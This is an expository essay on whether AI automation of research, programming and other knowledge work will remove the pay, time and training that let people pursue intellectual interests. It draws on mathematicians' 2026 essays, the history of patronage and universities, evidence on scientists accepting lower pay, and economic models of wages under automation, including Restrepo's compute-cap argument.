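# Whether automating knowledge work removes the economic basis for pursuing intellectual interests

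## What the claim says and who makes it

Some people earn their living by thinking about questions they would think about anyway. Pierre Deligne, a Belgian mathematician who won the Abel Prize in 2013, said he was pleased to discover as a student that "one could earn one's living by playing". In 2026, some mathematicians, scientists and engineers published their fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will close off this way of life. They reason that once machines do research, design and programming better and more cheaply than people, nobody will pay people to do it, and the time, training and colleagues that came with the pay will disappear too.

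The number theorist Michael Harris repeated Deligne's remark in a June 2026 essay for Boston Review. He called mathematical research one of the rare remaining examples of "unalienated labor" and asked, "For how much longer?" The term goes back to Karl Marx. Alienated labour is, roughly, work that people do on someone else's orders and for someone else's ends. They hand over the results, and they would stop if the wages did. A research mathematician with a secure post mostly chooses the problem, publishes the answer for anyone to use, and might well carry on unpaid if they could pay the rent some other way.

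For contrast, Harris described an email his department received in late January from a firm called Handshake AI. It offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train an AI model to read and summarise scientific papers. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for tiny tasks, have earned less than $2 an hour. Despite the difference in pay, Harris considered both kinds of work alienated labour, because the results belong to the company that ordered them. On this view, a mathematician could earn more by the hour than before and still lose what Deligne was so pleased to find. But Harris ended with a code of ethics for AI in mathematics that he had helped to bring about, and took it as a sign that mathematicians still "have a choice".

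### Four terms and four cases

A job like Deligne's combines several things that are separate in other people's lives. An *intellectual interest* is a question or subject that a person would pursue for its own sake, with or without pay. A *livelihood* is the income a person lives on, wherever it comes from. The *economic basis* of an interest is broader and includes the income, free time, training, equipment and colleagues that make years of serious pursuit possible. *Meaningful work* is work that the person doing it finds worthwhile apart from the pay.

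A tenured number theorist gets all of these from one employer. The salary provides a livelihood, the job is to pursue the interest, and the university also provides a library, seminars and students. Losing the post would take away nearly all of this.

Some people earn a living in one job and pursue their intellectual interests outside it. Albert Einstein, who did physics while working as a patent clerk, is the famous case. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak lists others who paid for their science by other means: Fermat practised law, Newton worked at the Royal Mint, Lavoisier collected taxes, and Darwin had private money. According to the Abel Prize's *Pierre Deligne* (2021), a short official biography, Deligne went to university intending to teach high school and keep mathematics as a hobby. Someone who lives this way depends on a salary and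 free evenings. AI's progress in physics may not threaten a patent clerk's salary, since the patent office has no stake in the physics. But examining patents is itself *knowledge work*, meaning paid work whose main product is ideas, analysis, designs, text or code, so a machine that took over the clerk's job would also end the income that supports the physics.

A well-paid engineer who finds the job dull has a good livelihood but no meaningful work. Losing the job would take away the engineer's income, but it would affect an intellectual interest only if that income supported one outside work. A retired amateur who studies number theory on a pension has an interest, a livelihood, plenty of time, and no job for AI to take, but may lack training and company. Barak emphasizes company because patrons, academies and universities have come and gone, while a community of peers is the one constant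 he finds from Archimedes onward.

### The argument in four premises

The argument is a composite, since different writers supply different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Most people who pursue a demanding intellectual interest seriously can do so because someone pays them.
2. The payer wants the output, and until now has needed people to get it.
3. AI supplies that output better and more cheaply, so the pay ends.
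4. Nothing else will supply the income, the time and the training.

Therefore the economic basis for pursuing intellectual interests goes.

The statements about who pays and why describe the present. The other two are forecasts, one about technology and markets and the other mostly about politics.

Researchers often acknowledge that they depend on others to pay for their work. In *Large language models are not the problem* (2026), an astrophysicist calls it an "extraordinary privilege" to be paid by taxpayers, foundations and individual donors for work that brings such joy. The astrophysicist adds that this privilege is neither permanent nor unconditional.

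In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, an essay that calls for total opposition to AI in the field, Max Weinreich (2026) finds it difficult to see "why a human should be paid to prompt a computer". If universities can generate papers at will, they have little reason to hire expensive professors, and mathematicians have little to tell politicians when they ask for funds. Defending mathematics for the pleasure it gives may not help, because music and art also give pleasure and struggle for support, as the essay *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) points out.

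The software engineer Fernando Borretti makes the same case about programming in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us* (2026). Borretti finds the work meaningful and intellectually rewarding, "but users just want working software", and a subscription to an AI model that writes it costs $20 a month. The argument rests on a simple model of a buyer, who scores each option by a weighted sum, u = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, and picks the highest. Each x measures a feature of the option, such as its price, its speed or the presence of a human maker, and each α is the weight the buyer gives that feature. Machine work keeps getting faster and cheaper, while human work gets more expensive because wages have to keep up with those elsewhere in the economy, an effect named after the economist William Baumol. Eventually, only a buyer who puts an extreme weight on the human maker will still choose the person.

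Borretti also argues that the last 250 years, in which automation made work safer, better paid and more interesting, are no reason for comfort. Until recently, machines could take over only tasks for which someone could write a complete procedure, and Borretti considers such tasks drudgery by definition. People moved up to the work that was left. Software that doesn't need a written procedure isn't limited to dull work. In his view, engineers still have jobs in 2026 because current models lack lasting memory and organise large programs badly, and companies are spending trillions of dollars to remove those limits.

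In September 2026 OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) working together. David Hogg (2026) had already reported in February, in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, that language models could design, execute, write up and referee data-analysis projects in astrophysics.

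Premise 3 conflates machines doing the work better with people no longer being paid to do it, but the first does not by itself cause the second. The mathematicians Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich (2026) separate the two in *The Dialectical Theorem*. Their "Solved Axiom" is that an AI can solve, without a human, any problem that the two can solve together. Their "Doom Premise" adds that, if the axiom holds, demand for professional human mathematicians vanishes, and their "Funding Premise" adds that public agencies, philanthropists and companies stop paying for human research. Kontorovich argues only against the Doom Premise. Both mathematicians accept the other two for the sake of argument, although neither believes that the axiom describes present AI. Kontorovich expects demand for human experts to survive even if the axiom comes true and outside funding disappears.

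Hogg's version fits the premises least well because it has a different view of why funders pay. Hogg maintains that astrophysics has almost no practical use, so its grants are in effect gifts. The danger Hogg describes comes instead from the volume of machine-written papers. Hogg estimates that a language model could finish a project about 100,000 times as fast as a capable human team. Some 10,000 copies would produce papers at 100 million to a billion times the rate of one person, and astronomers have a duty to read and cite whatever bears on their own work. If they gave up and let the machines do the work, they would stop learning the craft, since people learn it only by doing it. Astrophysics at universities would then end without any funder deciding to end it. Hogg describes this as the outcome of an extreme policy, which Hogg opposes.

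The premise that writers defend least is that nothing else will fill the gap, perhaps because it seems obvious to people who have spent their whole careers in universities. Their stated fears are mostly about training. Koberda worries most about a break in the training of mathematicians, from which a human culture of mathematics could not recover. Weinreich reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, had by then stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career. Tsimerman expects the work left for people to look very different and, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), is "unsure" that it would be viable as a profession. Barak is calmer, arguing that the ways of funding mathematicians have changed before and can change again.

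Mathematicians dominate this literature, but some of them think the argument applies well beyond mathematics. Drew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told The Washington Post, in *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, that AI companies chose mathematics as a proxy for almost any activity that requires intelligence, and that mathematicians may be "the canaries in the coal mine".

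### The companion claim

A separate worry often accompanies the economic one. Even if people keep their income, time and training, the pursuit might lose its point because a machine will already have found the answer or could find it in an afternoon. A reader who wrote to the blog Computational Complexity (2026) in February accepted that AI would leave the pleasure of understanding intact, but asked whether science loses part of its magic when a machine solves problems better, since the struggle is perhaps the most fascinating part. In *Hostages*, Ernesto Mordecki (2026) lists "the joy of having an idea that solves it" among the things mathematicians have handed over. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, writes of dread at losing work as a source of meaning.

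In *what if people value their work mattering*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, an economist assumes that everyone gets an equal share of all output and shows that people could still end up worse off. This happens if consumption cannot make up for the loss of *mattering*, the sense that one's own contribution makes a difference to the result. One participant in the discussion granted that society could keep paying mathematicians, but thought it could not restore their ability to make new discoveries and know that these added to knowledge.

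The two claims are independent. The economic argument barely applies to a retired amateur, who has no salary to lose, but the companion claim applies fully. A number theorist who enjoys working through a proof regardless of who found it first risks losing only the salary.

### The hope that machines would free people to think

An older tradition expected almost the opposite. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the slump, the economist John Maynard Keynes called job losses "technological unemployment" when they occur because people learn to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this would be temporary. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times higher by 2030, barring major wars and a large rise in population, because capital growing at 2 per cent a year multiplies about seven and a half times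 in a century and technology was also improving. He conceded that needs arising from the desire to outdo other people might have no limit, but he thought the rest could be met and people would then turn their energies to "non-economic purposes". He expected three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to satisfy any remaining urge to work.

Keynes viewed the age of leisure he forecast with "dread", because people had long been trained to strive and not to enjoy. He thought most of the rich of his day, who already had the leisure, had used it badly. His forecast has so far been wrong for a different reason. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*.

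Bertrand Russell's *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) argues that the effect of labor-saving inventions depends on who gets the gains. Russell imagines an invention that doubles what each worker in a pin factory can make, when the world needs no more pins. He says a sensible society would halve everyone's hours, but in the actual one half the workers stay on full time and the rest lose their jobs, so the same amount of leisure causes misery. With a four-hour day for all, he writes, "every person possessed of scientific curiosity will be able to indulge it", and painters could paint without starving.

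Russell also thought the curiosity would be better. He wrote that the old leisure class had produced one Darwin but tens of thousands of fox-hunting country gentlemen. In his view, universities supported thought more systematically, but they organised research and tended to discourage anyone with an original line. People who did not depend on their ideas for a living would not need to please "elderly pundits". He wanted longer schooling so that people would acquire tastes that would help them use leisure well.

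Neither man considered the kind of machine that worries Harris, one that proves theorems. Keynes was thinking of farms, mines and factories, and in both essays everyone still has a few hours of paid work to live on.

Tarik Aougab's position in *Navigating the AI Crisis* (2026), a guide for mathematics students dated 9 September, falls between this hope and the fear. Aougab wants to protect people's access to "the time, space, and resources" to think deeply about mathematics and make it their own, and calls the profession of research mathematician "just a proxy for this". The profession's death might not be so bad, in Aougab's view, if it coincided with broad economic policies such as "a genuine universal basic income", which would let people spend their days thinking and writing. A universal basic income is regular cash for every individual, with no requirement to work. In terms of the four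 premises, Aougab accepts that the pay may end but thinks the outcome depends on whether anything replaces it.

Aougab dismisses the companion claim, arguing that mathematics is a human practice like dancing or speech. Machines could not do all of it, just as they could not do all the dancing, and by definition they cannot outdo people at people talking to one another. It could, however, become virtually impossible for anyone to reach professional expertise, and Aougab calls a future in which fewer people than today have time for mathematics "terribly bleak". Much of the guide is about things on Aougab's list that money alone would not supply: seminars, conversation, and unions to bargain over working conditions. Aougab wrote it partly out of frustration with distinguished colleagues near retirement, who find it easy to contemplate the end of the profession and seldom mention their students.

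## Who pays for intellectual work, and for what

The profession that Aougab calls a proxy for time to think is fairly young. For most of recorded history, people who worked on mathematics or the natural world got their money in other ways. The argument assumes that most serious pursuit of an interest depends on someone paying for it, and that whoever pays wants the results and has needed people to get them. These assumptions hold much better for some of the older arrangements than for others.

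### How curiosity has found its money

In 1610 Galileo named the four moons he had just found around Jupiter after the Medici family, and Cosimo II de' Medici, Grand Duke of Tuscany, made him court mathematician and philosopher. The post came with a salary from the University of Pisa and no duty to teach there. Cosimo gained only glory from the moons. Barak's essay on Windows on Theory puts Archimedes, who advised King Hiero II, and al-Khwarizmi, whom the Abbasid caliphs supported, in much the same position as Galileo.

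Others relied on family money. Charles Darwin's father paid his way on the *Beagle* from 1831, and Darwin had never held a paid scientific post when he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. William Herschel was working as an organist and music teacher in Bath when he discovered Uranus in 1781. The next year George III offered him £200 a year to give up music for astronomy, and Herschel accepted, although he had earned considerably more from music.

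According to Barak, states began to pay for pure research only with the royal academies and research universities, from the seventeenth century onwards. This is true of Paris, where Louis XIV's government paid the members of its Academy of Sciences from 1666, but not of the Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, which charged its fellows a subscription. Scholars on a royal salary weren't always free to choose their work. Leonhard Euler, who joined the Berlin academy in 1741, produced an enormous amount of mathematics there but also advised Frederick the Great on canals, lotteries and the palace waterworks.

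The University of Berlin, which opened in 1810, became the model for universities where the same person taught and did research. Over the nineteenth century, German universities made published research the normal route to a professor's chair, and American universities copied them, starting with Johns Hopkins in 1876. Research became a career instead of something that depended on favour, although the people who pursued it were also teachers.

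Intellectual work gained three more sources of money in the twentieth century. The telephone company AT&T set up Bell Laboratories in 1925 and in effect paid for it through its customers' phone bills. Claude Shannon worked out the mathematical theory of information there and published it in 1948. In 1930 Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld, who had sold their New Jersey department store the year before, endowed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which has no students to teach and sells nothing. Deligne, who was pleased to earn a living by playing, joined it in 1984. In 1950 the United States created the National Science Foundation, which gives grants to researchers who propose projects.

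Salaried research became an ordinary career in German universities during the nineteenth century, but it became widespread only after 1945, when governments began to fund projects on a large scale and universities grew to take in many more students. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 government survey of Americans with doctorates in science and engineering, in which 42% worked at educational institutions, 37% at private companies and 15% at non-profit organisations or government agencies.

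This history supports a weaker version of the premise about pay. Everyone in it had an economic basis for their work. Darwin had an allowance, and Herschel had fees from pupils and enough free evenings to build telescopes. But for most of the period, the money did not come from an employer who wanted research.

### What the payer buys

Researchers usually enjoy choosing a problem, understanding it, and telling other people who care. Payers have mostly wanted something else, such as prestige for Cosimo or a better telephone network for AT&T. In sixteenth-century Italy, as Barak recounts on Windows on Theory, mathematicians won posts by beating rivals in equation-solving contests. A method was worth more to its owner while nobody else had it, so mathematicians kept their formulas secret instead of publishing them, including the solution of the cubic equation.

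A company laboratory comes closest to what the argument assumes. The company employs scientists to get results it can use, and would presumably accept the same results from a cheaper machine.

Governments that give grants hope for useful results eventually, but nobody can say which projects will produce them. Barak gives the example of number theory. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that no one had found a military use for it, but it now underlies public-key cryptography, which protects military and commercial messages. Governments also want trained people, and a grant that pays a doctoral student helps train one whether or not the project succeeds. Where a funder expects no practical use, as Hogg thinks is true of astrophysics, a machine that produces the results more cheaply doesn't obviously remove the reason for the grant.

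Universities don't commission research. A university typically pays a scholar's salary and leaves others in the field to judge the work, and tenure makes the post hard to take away. Barak points out that this leaves scientists with remarkably little direct oversight from their employers. Universities can accept this because most of what they need from professors is teaching, which they can count, and the rest is reputation.

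Income from teaching can also pay for research. Suppose a mathematics department has 10,000 course enrolments a year, most of them by future engineers, economists and nurses who need calculus or statistics. If the university funds 40 professors on that basis, there is one for every 250 enrolments. If each professor also spends two days a week on research, the teaching income pays for that time too, even though no student asked for the research.

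If enrolments fall by 20%, to 8,000, the university can justify only 32 posts at 250 enrolments per post, eight fewer than before. Cutting those eight posts would also remove sixteen days of research a week, even though the department's theorems are as good as they were. A machine that could prove every theorem the department proves would leave the case for all 40 posts intact, as long as enrolments stayed at 10,000 and the university still wanted people to teach the students. A mathematician's job in such a department is therefore more at risk from an AI tutor, or from students who no longer see the point of calculus, than from an AI that proves theorems.

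Real departments don't follow the ratio so neatly. Because of tenure, a university usually cuts posts by not replacing people who retire, which takes years and hurts young academics most. Paid research time can also fall while enrolments hold up, because a dean can hire lecturers only to teach. Such a lecturer could cover the same 250 enrolments, or more, for less money. So the subsidy depends on a convention that people who teach a subject should also add to it. If administrators came to believe that machines add to it better, they might drop the convention, and professors could lose their research time even if the university lost no students.

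Myers and colleagues surveyed professors at about 150 of the most research-intensive American universities in late 2022 and early 2023. The 4,357 who replied, about 3% of those invited, had publication and grant records broadly similar to those of non-respondents. They worked roughly 50 hours a week and earned about $150,000 a year on average. They expected an average of $85,000 a year in guaranteed research money, but with a standard deviation of $200,000, many must have had very little. About 57% had tenure, and another 22% were outside the tenure system, on contracts averaging about two and a half years. Even for those with tenure, time to think is less secure than salary. Older professors spend fewer hours on research, and much of the drop comes from administrative duties, which often jump after tenure.

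Teaching is more than a condition that researchers accept in return for research time. Janger and Nowotny (2013), in *Career choices in academia*, asked academics to choose between hypothetical jobs. Researchers both early and later in their careers preferred a balance of teaching and research, and they valued good colleagues and access to grants. Younger researchers also wanted early independence and a prospect of tenure. For people with these preferences, a stipend to think at home would replace only part of what a university provides.

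### How many people live this way

Few people have jobs like these. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and describe the United States in May 2025. The shares are those figures divided by the total.

| Occupation | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Mean annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 2,030 | 0.0013% | $129,260 |
| Mathematics lecturers | 47,670 | 0.03% | $91,550 |
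| Life scientists | 386,900 | 0.25% | $107,350 |
| Physical scientists | 264,650 | 0.17% | $108,140 |
| Social scientists and related workers | 288,600 | 0.19% | $106,250 |
| Engineers | 1,800,740 | 1.16% | $119,640 |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | 100% | $69,770 |

The figure for mathematicians is so small partly because of how the Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies jobs. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines mathematicians as people who do research in pure mathematics or apply mathematics to problems in other fields. The Bureau counts a professor who proves theorems and also teaches as a mathematics lecturer, alongside people who only teach. There are about 23 lecturers for every mathematician, which is consistent with a profession paid mostly for teaching.

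Together the groups in the table make up about 1.8% of American jobs. That overstates some things, since nearly half of the social scientists are clinical, counselling or school psychologists, most of whom spend their days with patients and pupils, and plenty of engineers don't find their work fascinating. It also leaves people out, because the survey counts professors of physics or history under teaching and doesn't cover the self-employed. Adding every other college and university teacher and all 1,687,890 software developers brings the total to about 3.7%. Even on that generous count, losing the jobs that pay people to pursue their interests would directly affect a small minority of workers.

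Pay also varies a lot within these groups. Half of American mathematics lecturers earn less than $79,940 and a tenth earn $49,180 or less, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 25-1022.00*. A lecturer at the bottom of that range who teaches elementary algebra to several large classes has the livelihood but may have almost none of the freedom that Deligne described.

Far more people than this find their work meaningful, which is a looser condition. The economists Greg Kaplan and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl, whose research the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises, used an American time-use survey from 2010, 2012 and 2013. It asked people how happy, sad, tired, stressed and in pain they had felt at particular moments of the day, and how meaningful the activity had seemed. They worked out how each occupation feels to the people in it, and then how the changing mix of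 occupations since 1950 would have altered these feelings on average.

"The Changing (Dis-)Utility of Work" found that as people moved from farms and factories to offices, work involved less pain and tiredness but more stress. Women shifted towards jobs that feel happier and more meaningful. Men shifted towards jobs that feel less happy and less meaningful, and the loss of meaning was concentrated among men with less education. The method assumes that a given job felt the same in 1950 as in 2010, so it can't detect whether a job became duller or livelier, and the paper treats its findings as suggestive.

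Machines had already changed which jobs exist, and less educated men were finding less meaning in paid work long before anyone worried about theorem provers. A meaningful job also need not involve an intellectual interest. A nurse may find the work deeply worthwhile and still have no wish to do it unpaid. The argument about AI concerns an unusual group of people, many of whom would do their work without pay.

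### What researchers give up in order to do research

Employers can pay less for a job if people like it enough to do some of it for nothing, or if it gives them more freedom. They have to pay extra to attract workers to dangerous or unpleasant jobs. Economists call these differences in pay *compensating differentials*. Herschel's £200 is an early example of the lower pay.

Measuring the discount is hard, because able people tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains the difficulty with a small model. Let SCI be 1 for a firm that lets its scientists take part in open science, for instance by publishing, and 0 for a firm that doesn't. The wage is then

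w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ) × SCI

Here γ is the scientist's ability and β₀ is what a unit of ability earns at a closed firm. The term βₛ is the extra value the firm gets from being open, and φ is the scientist's share of it. The term αₛ is the monetary value the scientist places on taking part in science. Wages are lower at open firms if αₛ is larger than φβₛ, that is, if taking part in science is worth more to the scientist than their share of the firm's gains.

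Suppose β₀ is $100,000, φβₛ is $5,000 and αₛ is $15,000. A scientist with γ = 1 gets $100,000 at a closed firm and $90,000 at an open one. A more able scientist, with γ = 1.5, gets $135,000 at an open firm. If open firms attract abler people, a survey comparing different scientists will show open firms paying more, even though each scientist at an open firm earns less than a closed firm would pay them.

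In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist. The scientist's ability is the same across those offers, so a difference in salary should reflect the jobs. Stern collected 164 offers made to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and had more than one offer. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue existing projects.

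Comparing different people suggested, as the model predicts, that science-minded employers paid more. But among offers made to the same person, the more scientific ones came with lower salaries. This held when Stern excluded university jobs, which differ from company jobs in many other ways.

The sample is small and comes from a single field. Williams lists the assumptions Stern had to make, including that all the offers were equally serious and that firms with open policies knew no more or less about the candidates than other firms did. Stern tested some of these as far as he could. Williams also notes that the taste for science may partly be ambition. A biologist could accept less pay in order to publish because publishing will help them get a better job later, in which case the pay cut is weak evidence of curiosity.

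Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach (2014) confirm in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* that the discount exists, but find that scientists differ widely in their willingness to accept it. They surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would hardly give up publishing at any price, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for nothing. Candidates who cared about recognition from colleagues or about contributing to society wanted more pay in exchange for giving up publishing, and those who cared about money wanted less. Those who rated their own ability highly also wanted more, but they were more expensive to hire even when the firm let them publish.

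*The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of Sauermann and Roach's research, used a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, some of whom seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The claim that losing research jobs means losing a beloved pursuit is therefore too broad, because for many scientists research appears to be just a job. But a scientist who is indifferent to publishing might still care a great deal about choosing which problems to study.

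Professors would also give up salary for better working conditions. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used the survey of American professors described above, which included hypothetical choices between salary and other benefits. The median professor would give up $68 to avoid one hour of administration, which is more than the average hourly wage of about $58 implied by the survey's average income and hours. For a dollar of research funding, though, the median professor would give up only 10 cents of salary. This is probably less because professors lack interest in their subject than because grants mostly buy equipment and assistants, while many professors are shorter of time. Since the choices were hypothetical, respondents may have offered more salary than they would actually give up.

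The discount also helps to explain why universities do the kind of research that companies avoid. Williams describes a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein in which scientists can earn R in some ordinary job, such as driving a taxi. A university promises to let them choose their own approach and pays R. A company insists on the approach that is most profitable, and has to pay

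R + (1 − α)z

where z is what it costs a scientist, in money, to work on the wrong thing, and α is the chance that the scientist would have picked the profitable approach anyway. If R is $80,000, z is $30,000 and α is one half, the company pays $95,000.

Williams's example is a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages of research. If each stage has an even chance of success, the project is worth up to $5 billion before the last stage, and a company will gladly pay extra to keep its scientists on course. Before the first stage it is worth less than $10 million, because all ten stages still have to succeed, and a saving on salaries may decide whether anyone does the work. In the model, a long enough line of research isn't viable if companies have to do all of it, so some of the work has to go to another employer whose researchers accept lower salaries in exchange for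 freedom.

This gives human researchers some protection against cheaper competition, because people who love the work will do it for less. But the scientists in the model have no wealth of their own, so they can't afford to work for less than R, the wage they could earn driving a taxi. R can also fall. If AI lowers what a mathematician could earn in finance or software, a university or any other payer that still wants a human in the post can hire that mathematician for less than before. People with private money can work for less than R. Darwin, for example, was willing to work for nothing and more or less did.

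## Whether cheaper machine work ends pay for human work

A patron like Cosimo might keep supporting a person whatever machines can do, but a company that buys results has less reason to. The argument that pay will stop once AI does the work better and more cheaply relies mainly on buyers of results. Economists have long studied how cheaper machines affect wages, and most would call this conclusion too quick, because pay can rise, fall or end depending on which parts of a job the machines take over and how much more of the product people then buy.

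### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists' task model treats a job as a bundle of tasks that machines take over one at a time. This *displacement* takes paid work away from people. But a machine can also *complement* human work by making the remaining tasks more valuable, and it can lead to new tasks.

Suppose an analyst writes reports that take ten hours each, six to gather data and four to interpret it, and charges $100 an hour. AI then gathers the data for almost nothing, so a report costs $400 instead of $1,000. If customers still buy 100 reports a year, analysts have 400 hours of work instead of 1,000. If the lower price attracts orders for 250 reports, they have 1,000 hours again. If it attracts more than that, they can raise their rates. Analysts' work and pay therefore depend a lot on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists mostly don't know. Alex Imas, an economist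 at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that they lack the data.

Pay also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. In his essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas summarises research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting software took over the simpler part of bookkeeping. The remaining work was more specialised, so fewer people qualified for it, and they earned more. Inventory systems took over the harder part of warehouse work, so more people could do the job and wages fell.

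Automation's effect on wages doesn't settle whether people can still earn a living from work they would do anyway. If machines took over finding data, an analyst who loved that part of the job and found interpretation tedious could end up better paid but with no interest left in the work.

The same forces work across a whole economy. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which workers whom AI can replace receive, in total,

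Y(α − Eκ)

Here Y is output, α is the share of output that replaceable workers received before AI, E is AI spending as a share of output, and κ is the share of that spending that goes to workers who complement AI. Suppose Y is 100, α is 0.4, E is 0.2 and κ is 0.5. The replaceable workers' pay falls from 40 to 30, and the complementary workers gain 10. The replaceable workers' pay returns to 40 only if output grows by a third.

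Pay can also rise while the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to people for working, falls. The labour share is currently about 60% in the United States. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises the wage and lowers the labour share if AI is a fairly good substitute for labour but not too good. If physical capital, such as buildings and equipment, receives a third of income, this happens when the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, is between 1 and 3. In a simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% without new tasks for workers and about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation.

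In all these cases, people still have work that AI can't do, or they help make the AI. Borretti fears that this will stop being true in software.

### When machines can do every task

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen then. Restrepo wrote the chapter for a conference volume on the economics of very advanced AI, and has been on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

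Restrepo's chapter assumes that for every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of *compute* would reproduce what a person does. It also assumes that the total supply of compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing without end. Compute is the computing capacity that AI systems run on, and Restrepo includes the energy and machinery that physical work needs. These assumptions don't imply that replacing people is always worth the cost. On this view, enough compute could make up for even a therapist's human touch, though perhaps at an impractical price.

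Work of each kind then comes from people and machines together:

X = L + Q/α

L is hours of human work, Q is the compute used for the task, and α is now the compute needed to match one human hour. If α is 20 chip-hours, an extra 100 chip-hours do as much work as five human hours.

Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck work* and *supplementary work*. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs in order to keep growing. More precisely, if output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising without limit. Restrepo suggests that food, energy, logistics, security and the advance of science are bottlenecks, and that supplementary work includes arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, court judgments and perhaps academic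 economics.

The main result is that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which people often cite as reassurance. Under this principle, two countries can both gain from trade if each concentrates on what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. By analogy, people should always have some work to themselves.

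In the slides for a talk, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo uses bread and wine to explain why the analogy with trade fails. Suppose AI bakes the bread and people make the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread grows too, but the number of winemakers stays the same. If wine is a bottleneck, an extra bottle becomes more and more valuable, until it is worth moving some compute from bread to wine. People can go on making wine, but AI now makes it too. Ricardo's principle allows this, because it requires only one of the two countries to specialise. A country large enough can make both goods and set their prices.

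Once AI does all the bottleneck work, an hour of human work is worth whatever compute it saves. If everything is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A(Q + ΣCH)

and someone with a given skill earns

W = A × C

A is the value of one unit of compute, H is the number of people with the skill, and C is the compute needed to replace one of them at whichever of the skill's tasks is hardest for a computer.

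If it takes 20 chip-hours to reproduce an expert's hour, and a chip-hour costs $3, the expert's pay cannot exceed $60 an hour, because an employer could get the same work from a machine for that price. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 2 chip-hours, the cap falls to $6. The cap stays above zero because the chips have other uses, which can also push it up. Patel pointed out in the June interview that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. The explanation offered was that smarter models make an hour on the chip worth more. But the rent would have to rise from $3 to $30 to offset a fall from 20 chip-hours to 2.

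Pay for supplementary work is also capped at the cost of the compute that could do it. Some of this work may remain entirely human, but only because people do it for less than that. If their pay rose above the cap, employers would automate the work.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that wages taken together never fall below their level before AI. A small, representative group of workers sent to a zone without AI would produce as much as they did before AI. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, moving them would increase total output. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least as much outside as they would produce in the zone.

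Labour's share of income still goes to zero, because pay has a ceiling and the income from compute doesn't. Restrepo assumes a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion people perform at most about 10²⁸. He puts the total for all the world's computers at about 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate, and the physical potential at up to 10⁵⁴. By this measure, people still had far more computing power than machines when Restrepo wrote, but could end up with almost none of the total.

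A $6 cap is consistent with wages above the old average because the theorem is about total pay, so one group's pay can collapse if another's rises enough. Suppose AI could do every kind of work with the same amount of compute. Under Restrepo's formula, everyone would then earn the same real wage, at least as high as the old average. Cleaners would probably gain and mathematicians would probably lose, since mathematicians' higher pay reflects how few people can do the work.

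### Scientists and novelists under the cap

Restrepo lists science as bottleneck work, though only as an illustration. In the model, this does not protect scientists, because AI eventually does bottleneck work too, and they then earn only the value of the compute they save. They may also face this competition early, because Restrepo shows that an economy that starts out with less scientific knowledge than its resources could support should put extra compute into science during the transition.

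Novelists and academic economists might not be replaced by machines, but their wages can't keep rising with the economy. For people who care mostly about the work, this may be the better position. As the evidence on researchers' salaries showed, many of them accept less pay for more freedom, and in Restrepo's model supplementary work isn't worth automating because its pay is low. A poet who will write for $15 an hour won't be replaced by a machine that costs $40, but will have to find other work if $15 isn't enough to live on.

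Present pay may be a poor guide to future pay. If automation is limited by algorithms and compute is plentiful, a specialist's pay can stay high, or even rise, while AI takes over the work task by task. Pay then drops suddenly when AI learns the last task, because the specialist has nothing scarce left to sell. For example, a number theorist who can do one thing that AI can't might be very well paid until the month before AI can do it. If compute is the limit, pay falls gradually.

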